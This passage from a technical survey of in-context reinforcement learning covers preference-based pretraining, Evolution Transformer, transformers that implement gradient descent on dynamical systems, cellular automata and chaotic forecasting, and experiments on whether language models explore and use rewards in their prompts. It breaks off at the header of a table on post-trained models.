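Taking a maximum also has the drawback of favouring any action whose value the model overestimates. If the records rarely contain that action, they offer little evidence to correct the estimate. In bandit tests designed to expose this fault, Lin and colleagues found that a softer form of the maximum reduced harmful choices but did not eliminate them.

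### Preferences in place of rewards

Selection for reward can remain even when the model never receives a reward. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on comparisons between two actions in the same state in one version, and between two whole trajectories in another.

For pairs of actions, the model learns by maximising

log σ(β [log π(a⁺ | s, D) − λ log π(a⁻ | s, D)]),

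where a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other action, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β sets the scale. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the model gains more from making the preferred action likely than from making the other one unlikely. Without this adjustment, it could satisfy the objective by spreading its probability over other poor actions.

Comparisons of whole trajectories don't show which steps were good, so Dong and colleagues train another transformer to assign a reward to every step, such that the preferred trajectory tends to have the higher total. They then use these estimated rewards in the Decision Importance Transformer, so the method selects by weight as well as by preference.

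These experiments used a hidden reward function to generate the comparisons, so the training data still depend on rewards even though the model's input omits them. A simulated judge chose between two actions with probabilities that depended on their optimal advantages, which assume the best possible play afterwards. If one action's optimal advantage is higher by 1, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time. The judge's preferences therefore provide information about long-term success that even a record of immediate rewards does not give directly.

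The recorded behaviour was not purely random either. In Dark Room, the researchers combined a random actor with one that sometimes took the optimal action. For the Meta-World robot arm, they used policies saved when SAC training reached 30% and 80% of optimal performance.

On unseen tasks, the model trained on pairs of actions usually did much better than the policies that produced its context. It matched the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in Dark Room when the context was of high quality, and outperformed it in Meta-World. Models trained on whole trajectories were weaker, as expected given their less detailed feedback. In every test, the context contained at most three trajectories, all collected by other policies. The results therefore show that a model can learn from preferences to adapt to a new task, but they don't show that it can learn to explore one.

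### Evolution Transformer

Evolutionary search improves solutions without anything people would ordinarily call an agent. *Evolution Transformer* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) uses an evolution strategy, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible solutions. In each generation, the strategy draws candidates from the distribution and measures how well each one performs (its fitness). It then shifts the distribution towards the better candidates and adjusts its width.

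Lange and colleagues recorded several such algorithms as they searched for the best points of standard mathematical test functions. Each candidate solution had five numbers, each generation had ten candidates, and each record covered 32 generations. A transformer then learned to predict how the algorithm would change its distribution after each generation, without conducting a search itself during training.

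At test time, the transformer's predictions became the actual changes. If μ and σ are the centre and width of the distribution in one dimension, the updates are

μ ← μ + η₁ × σ × m and σ ← σ × exp(η₂ × v),

where m and v are the model's outputs and η₁ and η₂ are adjustable step sizes. The weights of the transformer stayed fixed, so any progress depended on the record of candidates and fitness scores in its context.

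The model improved solutions on functions absent from its training data, and with different numbers of dimensions and candidates. It could also search for the weights of neural networks that classify handwritten digits or control simulated robots, a large step from five-dimensional test functions. On eight robot tasks, with 128 candidates per generation, it outperformed the standard evolutionary methods in the comparison.

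The network generalises partly because of its design. It uses the same weights for every dimension and ignores the order of the candidates, so it can handle any number of dimensions or candidates. Its inputs also include quantities that evolutionary algorithms commonly compute, such as estimates of the direction in which fitness rises. A plain transformer given the raw records might not generalise as well.

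Whether this counts as in-context reinforcement learning depends on what counts as an action. The transformer takes over the updates to the search distribution, so those updates can be treated as its actions and fitness as its reward. On that reading, it passes the four tests because its weights are frozen, the task is new, it generates its own experience, and its reward rises. The problem is closest to a bandit with infinitely many arms, because testing one candidate does not change the conditions for the next.

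The robot tasks involve sequences of actions, but a separate network chooses them. The transformer proposes weights for that network and receives a score for the whole episode, so it never has to identify which movement led to the reward. The records also contain update decisions that depend on past fitness, which algorithm distillation requires. Evolution Transformer extends that method beyond ordinary learning agents, but it does not show that a model can do without such decisions in its data.

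Lange and colleagues also tried training without the teacher. They began with an untrained transformer and made 64 copies with small random changes to their weights. Each copy searched the same functions, and they trained the transformer for one step on the best search record. They then repeated the process with new copies.

The model improved on the test functions and learned to optimise networks for digit classification and for balancing a pole on a cart. On a swinging-pendulum task, it improved at first and then got worse. Choosing the best record in every round selected for reward, even though no existing search algorithm supplied the updates to imitate.

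The table lists the actor and the place of selection for each method.

| Method | Actor in the records | Where selection enters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise distillation | A skilled demonstrator whose random actions fade out | The demonstrator's choices and the order of episodes | More than doubled the best return in its Dark Room data |
| Sorting by return | Any actor | The order of episodes and the target return | Unresolved because of a flaw in the evaluation |
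| State-action distillation | A random actor | The label, which is the best action in short random trials | Close to optimal labels in bandits and Dark Room, about half as good in Miniworld |
| Decision Importance Transformer | Actors that ignore reward in bandits, a noisy expert in Dark Room, learning agents in robot tasks | The weight of each action in the loss | Better than UCB on structured bandits; much better than no weights in Dark Room |
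| Q-target pretraining | A random actor, or an expert for comparison | The maximum in the value target and the choice of the highest value | Return of 14.46 in Dark Room from random data |
| Preference-based pretraining | Random and partly optimal actors in Dark Room, partly trained agents in Meta-World | Comparisons derived from a hidden reward | Adapted to new tasks from contexts that others had collected |
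| Evolution Transformer | An evolutionary search algorithm | Updates that depend on fitness | Transferred from small test functions to robot control |
| Evolution Transformer without a teacher | Altered copies of the model | The choice of the best search record | Improved on several tasks but was unstable on one |

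## Dynamical processes with no actor and no reward

All the methods in the previous section favour rewarded actions at some point. A record of passive dynamics, such as the swing of a pendulum or the evolution of a cellular automaton, contains no actions or rewards. A model trained on such records can still pass two of the four tests of in-context reinforcement learning, because an experimenter can freeze its weights and test its predictions on an unfamiliar system. The other two tests require the model to act and its return to rise, but a model that only forecasts takes no actions and receives no reward.

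### Regression inside a transformer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict simulated systems. In the simplest kind, the state s is a list of numbers that changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ + noise,

where W is a matrix. A new random W generates each training sequence, so the model cannot memorise one matrix and has to infer the current one from the context. The researchers also used systems that the model could observe only partly, and systems whose states passed through a random neural network at each step, which made them nonlinear.

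Suppose a point moves a quarter-turn around a circle at each step, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Its next position is (0, −1). The context contains no earlier move from (−1, 0), but only one matrix fits the first two moves, and it determines the third. Finding that matrix is a regression problem with the loss

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φ sᵢ‖²,

where Φ is the current estimate of W and the sum covers all the transitions in the context.

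von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can perform one step of gradient descent on this loss. Their construction requires each token to contain both the current state and the previous one. The layer then compares the present state with the starting state of every past transition, and adds up the states that followed, weighted by similarity. If the estimate starts at Φ = 0, the prediction is

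η Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁ (sᵢ · sₜ),

where η is the step size and the dot is the inner product. In the example, the inner product of (−1, 0) with (1, 0) is −1, and with (0, 1) it is 0. With η = 1, the prediction is −1 × (0, 1) = (0, −1), which is correct.

One step is not always enough. After a full turn the point is back at (1, 0), and the same formula gives (0, 2), twice the correct answer, because two of the four transitions now contribute. A second construction uses several layers to correct this. Together they approximately multiply the present state by

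(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹,

where the columns of S are the past states, I is the identity matrix and λ controls the regularisation. A single gradient step then gives the least-squares solution. In the example, SSᵀ is 2I, so with very weak regularisation the correction halves the prediction.

The trained networks closely resembled these constructions. Single-layer linear networks learned almost exactly the weights of the one-step version. In six-layer linear networks, an expression with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy.

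Complete transformers are harder to analyse, so von Oswald and colleagues trained linear decoders on their internal activity. After the first attention layer, a decoder could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the activity at the current position, which suggests the layer forms the pairs the construction needs. For partly observed systems, decoders could recover observations from further back, as expected when one observation does not determine the state. In later layers, decoders recovered the next state and the corrected present state more accurately as depth and context length increased.

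Decoders can detect information that a network does not use, so comparing prediction errors is also important. As context length increased, the errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell in almost the same way as those of the proposed algorithm after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformers.

The frozen models could also apply their procedure to ordinary regression problems, which they had not been trained on. Their errors fell as they received more input-output pairs. But they treated each output as if it led to the next, unrelated input, which made them less accurate.

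von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer because training produced a model that itself runs an optimization process. The quantity it optimizes is prediction error. The loss contains no preference for one state of the system over another, so a model that minimises it for a falling object predicts the fall and has no reason to prefer a soft landing.

### When training produces gradient descent

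Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied whether training finds the weights of the one-step construction. They used a one-layer linear transformer and noiseless systems with a diagonal W that preserves the size of each component. They proved that the trained transformer implements one step of gradient descent if the distribution of starting states meets a certain condition. The condition holds when the components of the starting state are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite moments. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a particular diagonal pattern.

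If the starting states don't meet the condition, the trained model generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent on the regression loss. Even when they do meet it, the model may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues show that the model fails to recover the true dynamics when starting states come from a standard normal distribution, and they identify a stricter condition that is necessary and sufficient for success.

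The circle example shows why a single step of fixed size can fail. If the circle has a radius of 2 instead of 1, the formula with η = 1 predicts (0, −8) after two moves, but the correct answer is (0, −2). The right step size depends on the scale of the starting state, which varies when starting states are normally distributed.

### Inferring the rule of a cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update together, each according to the states of nearby cells. In elementary automata, each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends on three cells. Three cells have eight configurations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

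*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) used rules that depend on five cells. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules of this kind. Given ten time steps from an unfamiliar rule, the model predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next step. Accuracy fell to 80% when the model had to predict two steps ahead directly, and below 75% for three or four steps.

Even a model that received the rule as input reached only about 75% accuracy three steps ahead, so inferring the rule was only part of the difficulty. Models trained to predict the intermediate states as well as the final one needed two layers to predict one step ahead and ten to predict four, which suggests that each further application of the rule takes additional layers.

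In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two-layer transformers predict one cell at a time. This let the models predict at least 99.99% of cells correctly on deterministic rules absent from training, even when they continued a pattern for many steps from their own predictions.

The models had to solve a problem of layout, because writing a two-dimensional grid as a sequence separates cells that are neighbours in the grid. The first layer gathers the states of the relevant neighbours. The second works as an induction head on the whole configuration and combines the states that followed its earlier occurrences. For rules that involve chance, the ideal prediction is

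P(y | c) = (n_cy + α) / (n_c + Vα),

where n_c is the number of times configuration c has occurred, n_cy is how often state y followed it, V is the number of possible states and α comes from the distribution of training rules. With two states and α = 1, if a configuration has occurred nine times and a 1 has followed seven times, the probability of another 1 is 8/11, or 73%.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained models' predictions and this kind of count was below 0.005. Accuracy fell when Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to the cells that the proposed mechanism uses, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect.

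The mechanism amounts to filling in a table. If a configuration has never occurred, the formula gives every state the same probability. The researchers chose test contexts that contained every configuration, so the models never had to predict what follows an unseen one. The regression procedure can do this, because in a linear system a few transitions determine what happens from any state.

When a model continues a pattern from its own predictions, those predictions enter its context, as actions would in online deployment. But the automaton does not respond to them, so the model gets no new evidence about the rule and cannot correct a mistaken guess by testing it.

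### Copying and inference in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail. Copying can be enough to make good short-range forecasts without knowing the system's laws.

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) tested a method that finds the stretch of context most similar to the latest observations and repeats what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, with 512 observations as context, it forecast more accurately than leading pretrained forecasting models, including one designed for dynamical systems. Several of the pretrained models tended to drift towards the average value, while another, Chronos, often copies from its context as this method does. An accurate forecast of an unfamiliar system is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred the system's laws.

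More recent work found a strategy other than copying. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained a two-layer transformer on one variable of one system and tested it on another, for 100 pairs of systems. The models forecast the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean.

One value of a single variable usually does not reveal a system's full state, but several successive values can. By Takens' theorem, if the states that the system settles into form a set of dimension d, 2d + 1 successive values are enough to reconstruct the set's main geometric features. Bao and colleagues found that the number of past values that best accounted for the model's predictions grew in proportion to the dimension of the test system, although the model had no direct information about that dimension. The model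 then appears to estimate how likely the system is to move from one region of the reconstructed space to another.

This strategy pools evidence from many transitions, whereas parroting copies a single match. It is closer to the counting found in cellular automata than to the discovery of an equation. The models did worse on systems whose short-range statistics differed more from those of the training system, so what they learned generalized only partly.

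One way to reduce this dependence is to train on more systems. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained a model on 20,000 synthetic chaotic systems. The model forecast unfamiliar chaotic systems and real experimental measurements without further training. It could also predict partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space, although it was trained only on ordinary differential equations.

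The clearest case of a model learning a law does not involve in-context learning. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) used the logistic map,

xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ (1 − xₜ),

in which the parameter r controls the long-term behaviour. For r between 2 and 3, x settles on a single value. Above 3, it alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. A transformer with 8,304 weights trained only on values of r from 2 to 3, yet it reproduced the doublings up to a cycle of 128 values. The intervals between successive doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, compared with a theoretical limit of 4.6692.

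The model received r as an input, so it did not have to infer r from the context. During training, it had learned how r affects each step, and it extrapolated this relationship to new values of r. When the link between r and the trajectories was broken in the training data, the doublings disappeared.

The distinction between copying and inference would matter to an agent because an agent often has to judge an action it has not yet tried. A model that copies can forecast only continuations that resemble something in its context.

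### Pretraining language models on automata

If passive data teach a model to infer rules from context, that ability might be useful elsewhere. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* by training models on automata before text. In a neural cellular automaton, the update rule is a small neural network. The researchers drew a new random network for each sequence and ran it on a 12×12 grid with ten possible states per cell. They excluded runs that were too regular, meaning those that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

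Transformers first learned to predict 164 million tokens of this data, then trained as usual on web text, mathematics or code. Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better) 4–6% lower than that of models trained from scratch. They also reached those models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

The automata prepared the model better than natural language did, even when the language data had about ten times as many tokens. The gains on reasoning problems were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

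When the later training data was code, the most useful automaton runs were those that compressed to 30–40% of their original size. For web text, they were those that stayed above 50%. The code itself compressed to 32% and the web text to 60–70%, so the automata helped most when they were roughly as complex as the later data. Automata with two cell states continued to bring gains as the amount of data grew, while the gains from those with ten or fifteen levelled off.

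Much of the benefit came through the attention layers. Resetting their weights after the first stage did more harm than resetting any other part. Compared with randomly initialised models, those trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that find earlier matches in the context. Lee and colleagues also found that training on automata worked better than a control that only improved the statistics of the starting weights.

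This is good evidence that training on passive data can build reusable machinery for in-context learning. The experiments included no control tasks, so they leave open whether that machinery helps a model act. The later training on text also changed all the weights and added a large amount of human-produced data.

### Markov chains before offline reinforcement learning

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the closest test of transfer to control. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of records. The researchers first trained a transformer to predict a Markov chain with 100 states and random transition probabilities, then fine-tuned it as a Decision Transformer on recorded trajectories of simulated walking robots. The table shows average scores over 12 datasets.

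| Data used before fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Markov chain in which each state depends on the previous five | 71.8 |
| Markov chain in which each state depends on the previous one | 73.6 |

Training first on independent random tokens, which have no sequential pattern to learn, added 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the best chain. Neither longer dependence within the chain nor much more predictable transitions helped. The researchers think it unlikely that useful features transferred from the chain to the robots. They suspect that the first stage made later optimisation smoother, so the gain seems to come mostly from a better initialisation.

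A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers applied the same idea to Conservative Q-Learning, a method that learns the values of actions. They used a simple network without attention. The method's average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9 after training on a random decision process, and to 83.7 after training on independent random data.

The chain experiment was also a poor test of whether in-context learning transfers. The same transition probabilities generated all the first-stage data, so the model could store them in its weights instead of inferring a rule from the context. In the experiments by von Oswald, Kazemian and Lee and their colleagues, each sequence had its own rule. Training on the chain improved the model, but the model learned to act from fine-tuning data that came from agents, and conditioning on return selected for reward.

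### Prediction errors as a reward for curiosity

A predictor might also contribute to action by supplying a reward. An agent could seek out the observations from which the predictor learns most, and so explore without an external goal. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined whether a frozen sequence model can supply such a reward, using a model that had learned to predict what happens after uniformly random actions in many environments. They used its predictions to calculate rewards for a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning.

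The ideal reward for this purpose is information gain,

I(sₜ; θ | hₜ),

which measures how much the observation sₜ should reveal about the environment's hidden parameters θ, given the history hₜ. A simpler reward is surprisal, the predictor's log loss on the observation. For an ideal predictor, expected surprisal equals

I(sₜ; θ | hₜ) + H(sₜ | hₜ, θ),

where the second term is the randomness that would remain even if θ were known.

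That second term can mislead an agent. Each toss of a coin known to be fair has a surprisal of 0.69 but provides no information about the coin, so an agent that seeks surprisal could watch the tosses forever. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the surprisal and information gain are both 0.69 for the first toss and zero for later tosses.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that measures how much an observation improves the model's predictions of later observations. Pure noise gives no reward, because it does not help to predict anything. But the reward is biased in environments whose state carries over from one step to the next. If a ball drifts at random, seeing its position helps to predict its next position, even for an observer who already knows exactly how it drifts. So the agent would receive reward for learning where the ball is, not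 only for learning how it moves.

The researchers prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable in general decision processes. For any reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities, the expected reward differs from the information gain in at least one process.

The obstacle disappears when each result depends only on the action and the hidden parameters, as in a series of separate experiments. The proposed reward then approaches information gain as the sequence grows. In tests, policies trained with this reward gathered useful data for estimating an unknown function, for the code-breaking game Mastermind, and for Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions transform stones. In noisy environments, policies trained on surprisal did worse than random actions.

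The work shows that a frozen predictor can help train an explorer, but it does not show that prediction alone produces an explorer. The predictor's training records included actions, and reinforcement learning selected the policy that earned the most reward.

### The missing link to action

None of these experiments shows in-context reinforcement learning from passive dynamics alone, and there appears to be no published experiment that does.

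| Experiment | Passive data only | New system with frozen weights | Acts | Return rises with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear systems (von Oswald and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No reward |
| Cellular automata (Burtsev; Kazemian and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No reward |
| Chaotic systems (Bao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No reward |
| Automata before text (Lee and colleagues) | No, text follows | Not the main test | No | No reward |
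| Markov chain before robot data (*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*) | No, agents' records follow | No, fine-tuned for the task | Yes | Not measured |
| Curiosity (Elmoznino and colleagues) | No, the records include random actions | Yes | Yes, through a separate policy | Not measured |

A model trained on freely swinging pendulums may infer the length of a new pendulum from a few swings, but its data contain no information about how a motor would change the motion. More accurate forecasting alone would not supply this information. Conditioning on return cannot supply it either, because the records contain no returns to condition on and no actions to predict.

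An engineer could connect the model to a planner that simulates the effects of different pushes and picks the one with the highest reward. The planner would then have to supply both the selection for reward and the information about what a push does, which the model lacks.

If the pendulums instead swing in a gusting wind and the records include the wind's strength, the model could learn how a push affects the motion. If an experimenter later let the model control a fan, wind strength would become its action, and the same records would count as those of a random actor. The model could predict the effects of its actions, but it would still need some form of selection for reward to choose among them.

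## Language models trained to predict text

Text falls between learning histories and passive dynamics. A language model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and code, few of which list actions with numerical rewards. But people wrote nearly all of these documents and chose their words for a purpose, so most text is agentic in the sense used here. Much of it also records people trying, failing and improving. For example, a programmer on a help forum might post code that crashes, quote the error message, and later post a corrected version. To predict that thread well, a model has to predict a better program after the error than before it, just as a distilled model has to predict an agent's improvement.

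Text also omits much of this process, because authors usually publish only the final draft. Many documents therefore resemble expert episodes more than learning histories. Only experiments can show whether a model trained on such a mixture improves by trial and error when it acts.

### Continuing a sorted series of attempts

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) asked language models to improve a robot's movements by continuing a pattern of numbers. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a marker to a cup. The prompt, the text given to the model, listed movements that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there. Each was written as its reward followed by a series of positions, and the rewards rose from about 70 to 90. The list ended with a reward of 100 and a starting position. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had some success continuing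 the list with a movement that scored above 90.

The researchers then varied the order of the movements and removed the reward labels. They concluded that a clear pattern across the movements was crucial. Such a pattern makes the task fairly easy, because each movement goes further along the same path and the model only has to extend that path.

A second task was modelled on Dark Room, but the reward depended on the final distance from the goal, so even a failed episode gave some guidance. The prompt began with 20 random walks sorted by return. The models could not immediately produce a better one, so the researchers let them act for 50 episodes. Before each episode, a program sorted the best episodes so far and set a target return higher than any of theirs. Afterwards, it replaced the target with the actual return. Text-davinci-003 consistently found the goal within 50 episodes, while some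 smaller models tended to repeat mediocre walks from the prompt.

The same approach worked for CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. After 100 random episodes, the models kept the pole up for longer on average over the next 100. Text-davinci-003 learned to balance the pole by moving the cart back and forth.

These results show in-context improvement on tasks unlike most of what appears in ordinary text. But in the grid task, the program selected for reward by keeping the best episodes, sorting them and requesting a higher return. The model contributed the ability to continue patterns, which does not depend entirely on what the tokens mean. Text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 visual puzzles written as digits, and it still solved 44 on average when random tokens replaced the digits.

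### Language models as evolution strategies

Evolution Transformer learned to search from the records of evolutionary algorithms. Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies*, used language models without such training for the same task. Their prompt lists candidate solutions from five earlier generations with their fitness scores, sorted from worst to best. Given a better score as a target, the model proposes the centre of the next generation. A program adds random noise to the model's answer to create new candidates, tests them and updates the prompt.

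This method beat random search and a simple hill-climbing algorithm on test functions with three or five dimensions. It also found weights for small neural networks (16 to 40 parameters) that controlled CartPole and a similar task.

In the experiments, putting the generations and candidates in random order instead of sorting them substantially reduced performance. A one-dimensional example suggests why. If the best candidates of three generations, from worst to best, are 20, 35 and 45, a model that continues the series will propose a number above 45, which is probably an improvement, even if the model ignores the fitness scores. In the order 35, 45, 20, the same numbers have no clear direction. GPT-4 also performed worse without the fitness information, so it apparently used more than the order.

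Smaller models tended to do better than larger ones of the same family. This is less surprising if success required only simple extrapolation rather than a deep understanding of the search problem. Exploration also came from the random noise, so the language model never had to choose when to explore.

### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

Good behaviour could come from continuing a pattern or from something closer to a reinforcement learning algorithm. To distinguish the two, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They looked for temporal-difference errors, the corrections that temporal-difference learning makes to its value estimates. For an action a in state s, the error is

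δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated value of an action. This is the earlier correction for state values, with the value of the best next action in place of the next state's value.

Suppose an agent values going left at 4. It goes left, receives no reward, and arrives in a state where its best action is worth 9. With a discount γ of 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91. With a step size of 0.1, the value of going left rises from 4 to 4.49, even though the move itself earned no reward.

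The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of active features. They trained separate autoencoders for three tasks and compared the features with the errors of a standard algorithm.

In a two-step task, Llama first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, and then chose left or right again for a reward. Its instructions were to collect as many points as possible, and the first seven of 30 episodes used random actions. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A Q-learning algorithm described Llama's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated past choices. One internal feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error.

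Llama only predicted the moves of Q-learning agents as they learned to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid; it did not act. Its predictions were more accurate when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Several features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the error.

Llama predicted the next word in a list generated by a random walk among 15 connected points, with no rewards. Each point had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Its features more closely resembled a map of which points the walk would visit in the longer run than a table of single steps. Temporal-difference learning can build such a map by treating visits the way it normally treats rewards.

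Some correlation is likely by chance among thousands of features, so the researchers also tested whether changing the features affected Llama's predictions. In the two-step task, setting the one feature to zero made Llama's choices worse and less like Q-learning. In the grid, removing four such features clearly reduced its accuracy, while removing the least correlated features from the same layers had very little effect. In the random walk, removing one feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

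This is good evidence that the features matter for the behaviour. The control is not fully convincing, though, because features unrelated to the error may be unimportant in general. A stricter control would remove features that are equally active but track something other than the error.

The random walk is the most relevant result for non-agentic data. The walk involved no rewards or reward-based choices, yet the same kind of temporal-difference signal appeared and helped prediction. Such a signal is therefore not evidence that a model seeks reward. However, the walk appeared only in the prompt, and Llama had developed the mechanisms for processing it while learning from human text.

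### Failures to explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the problem and the results so far, and the researchers varied its wording and format.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 often settled on a button too early. In five of ten runs, it never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds. The same happened in 2% of runs with UCB and 48% with a greedy rule that always picks the button with the best average so far. Yet GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, because some runs happened to settle on the best button almost at once. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 earned much less than the standard algorithms, so measuring only reward in a short test can miss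 a failure to explore.

When prompts asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button, it pressed all of them about equally often throughout. The only configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, 3% never pressed the best button in the second half. The share was 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the table, so the program that prepared the table did part of the learning.

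*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two generations of Google's Gemini. Without an explicit instruction to explore, the models often committed to poor arms early.

Newer models can still have this problem. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms names that hinted at the best arm or pointed to a wrong one. The table shows results after nine turns with three arms. Regret ranges from 0 to 1, and the exploration count is at most 3.

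| Model | Regret, helpful names | Exploration count | Regret, misleading names | Exploration count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

Qwen had no regret with helpful names because it guessed correctly and did not explore, so its perfect score is not evidence of learning. Gemini explored in both conditions, which raised its regret slightly when the names were helpful and lowered it a lot when they were misleading. With five arms and misleading names, Qwen's regret rose to 0.97. All three models are fairly small or inexpensive, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

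### The effect of rewards in the prompt

A model's answers can improve as its context grows even if the model doesn't use the rewards in it. Experiments that change or remove the rewards can test whether the model uses them, but they have given conflicting results.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort customer questions and other short texts into categories. The only feedback after each guess was whether it was right. On a task with 77 categories of banking questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy barely rose when the researchers removed or inverted the feedback. The models also learned when meaningless labels replaced the category names, although accuracy was lower, so they did not rely only on the names' meanings.

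However, the successful methods kept only correct guesses in the context. With the simplest method, the model failed to learn when the context also included mistakes. A program used the reward to filter out the mistakes, so the model could learn from the remaining examples much as it would from a teacher's correct answers. Monea and colleagues point out that the model still had to find those answers itself. Even so, the result is weaker evidence that a model can learn from failure. Models might have difficulty learning from mistakes partly because published text contains few discarded drafts, but the experiments did not test that.

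*Reward Is Enough* gives stronger evidence that models can use numerical rewards directly. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts to combine four numbers into 24. Each prompt included the model's previous attempts, with scores from another copy of GPT-4.1. The researchers alternately asked for something new and for the best answer based on past scores. The model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% for repeated attempts without feedback. Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts.

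Counting a puzzle as solved after any success favours methods that try many different answers. A further experiment partly addresses this concern by having the model reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, with only a score for each attempt. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while simple repeated sampling soon levelled off. It could not have remembered these abstracts, so the scores must have supplied some of the information.

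Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They had Qwen-3.5-9B make repeated attempts at programming problems and science tasks in a simulated world. Showing the model its past attempts improved its average score, but the gain was almost as large when the researchers reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values or left them out.

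They also gave six models fixed sets of past attempts, with true, reversed or random rewards. True rewards gave the best result in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. This figure probably understates the effect of reward, because ties don't count as wins for true rewards, even when a model solves a problem perfectly in all three conditions and the rewards cannot make a visible difference.

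Measuring how often the model copies past attempts avoids this difficulty. Without past attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of the model's programs matched one of ten stored attempts. With the attempts in the prompt but no rewards, 34.3% did. The model reproduced the worst attempt 0.7% of the time when it had not seen it, 3.1% when it had, and 2.5% when the prompt also gave its low reward. The reward therefore reduced copying of the worst attempt, but the model was still more likely to produce that attempt than if it had never seen it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the share of programs that matched it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

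A text predictor might be expected to behave this way, since words and phrases that have appeared once in a document are likely to appear again. An agent that learns from failure has to overcome that tendency.

Differences between the studies could explain much of the conflict. Monea and colleagues asked a new question each time, and reversing the feedback made their filter keep wrong answers. Kwon and colleagues repeated the same problem, so an earlier attempt could help regardless of its label. They also tested no models with more than 100 billion parameters. Larger models may use rewards better, but a fair test would apply the same reward changes to small and large models on the same tasks.

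### Base models and later training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Most models that people use then go through post-training, in which developers train them on good answers, on human preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning. All three methods favour responses that score well by some standard, so they select for reward after the prediction stage.

This matters because most of the evidence comes from post-trained models.

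| Study | Models | Selection in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
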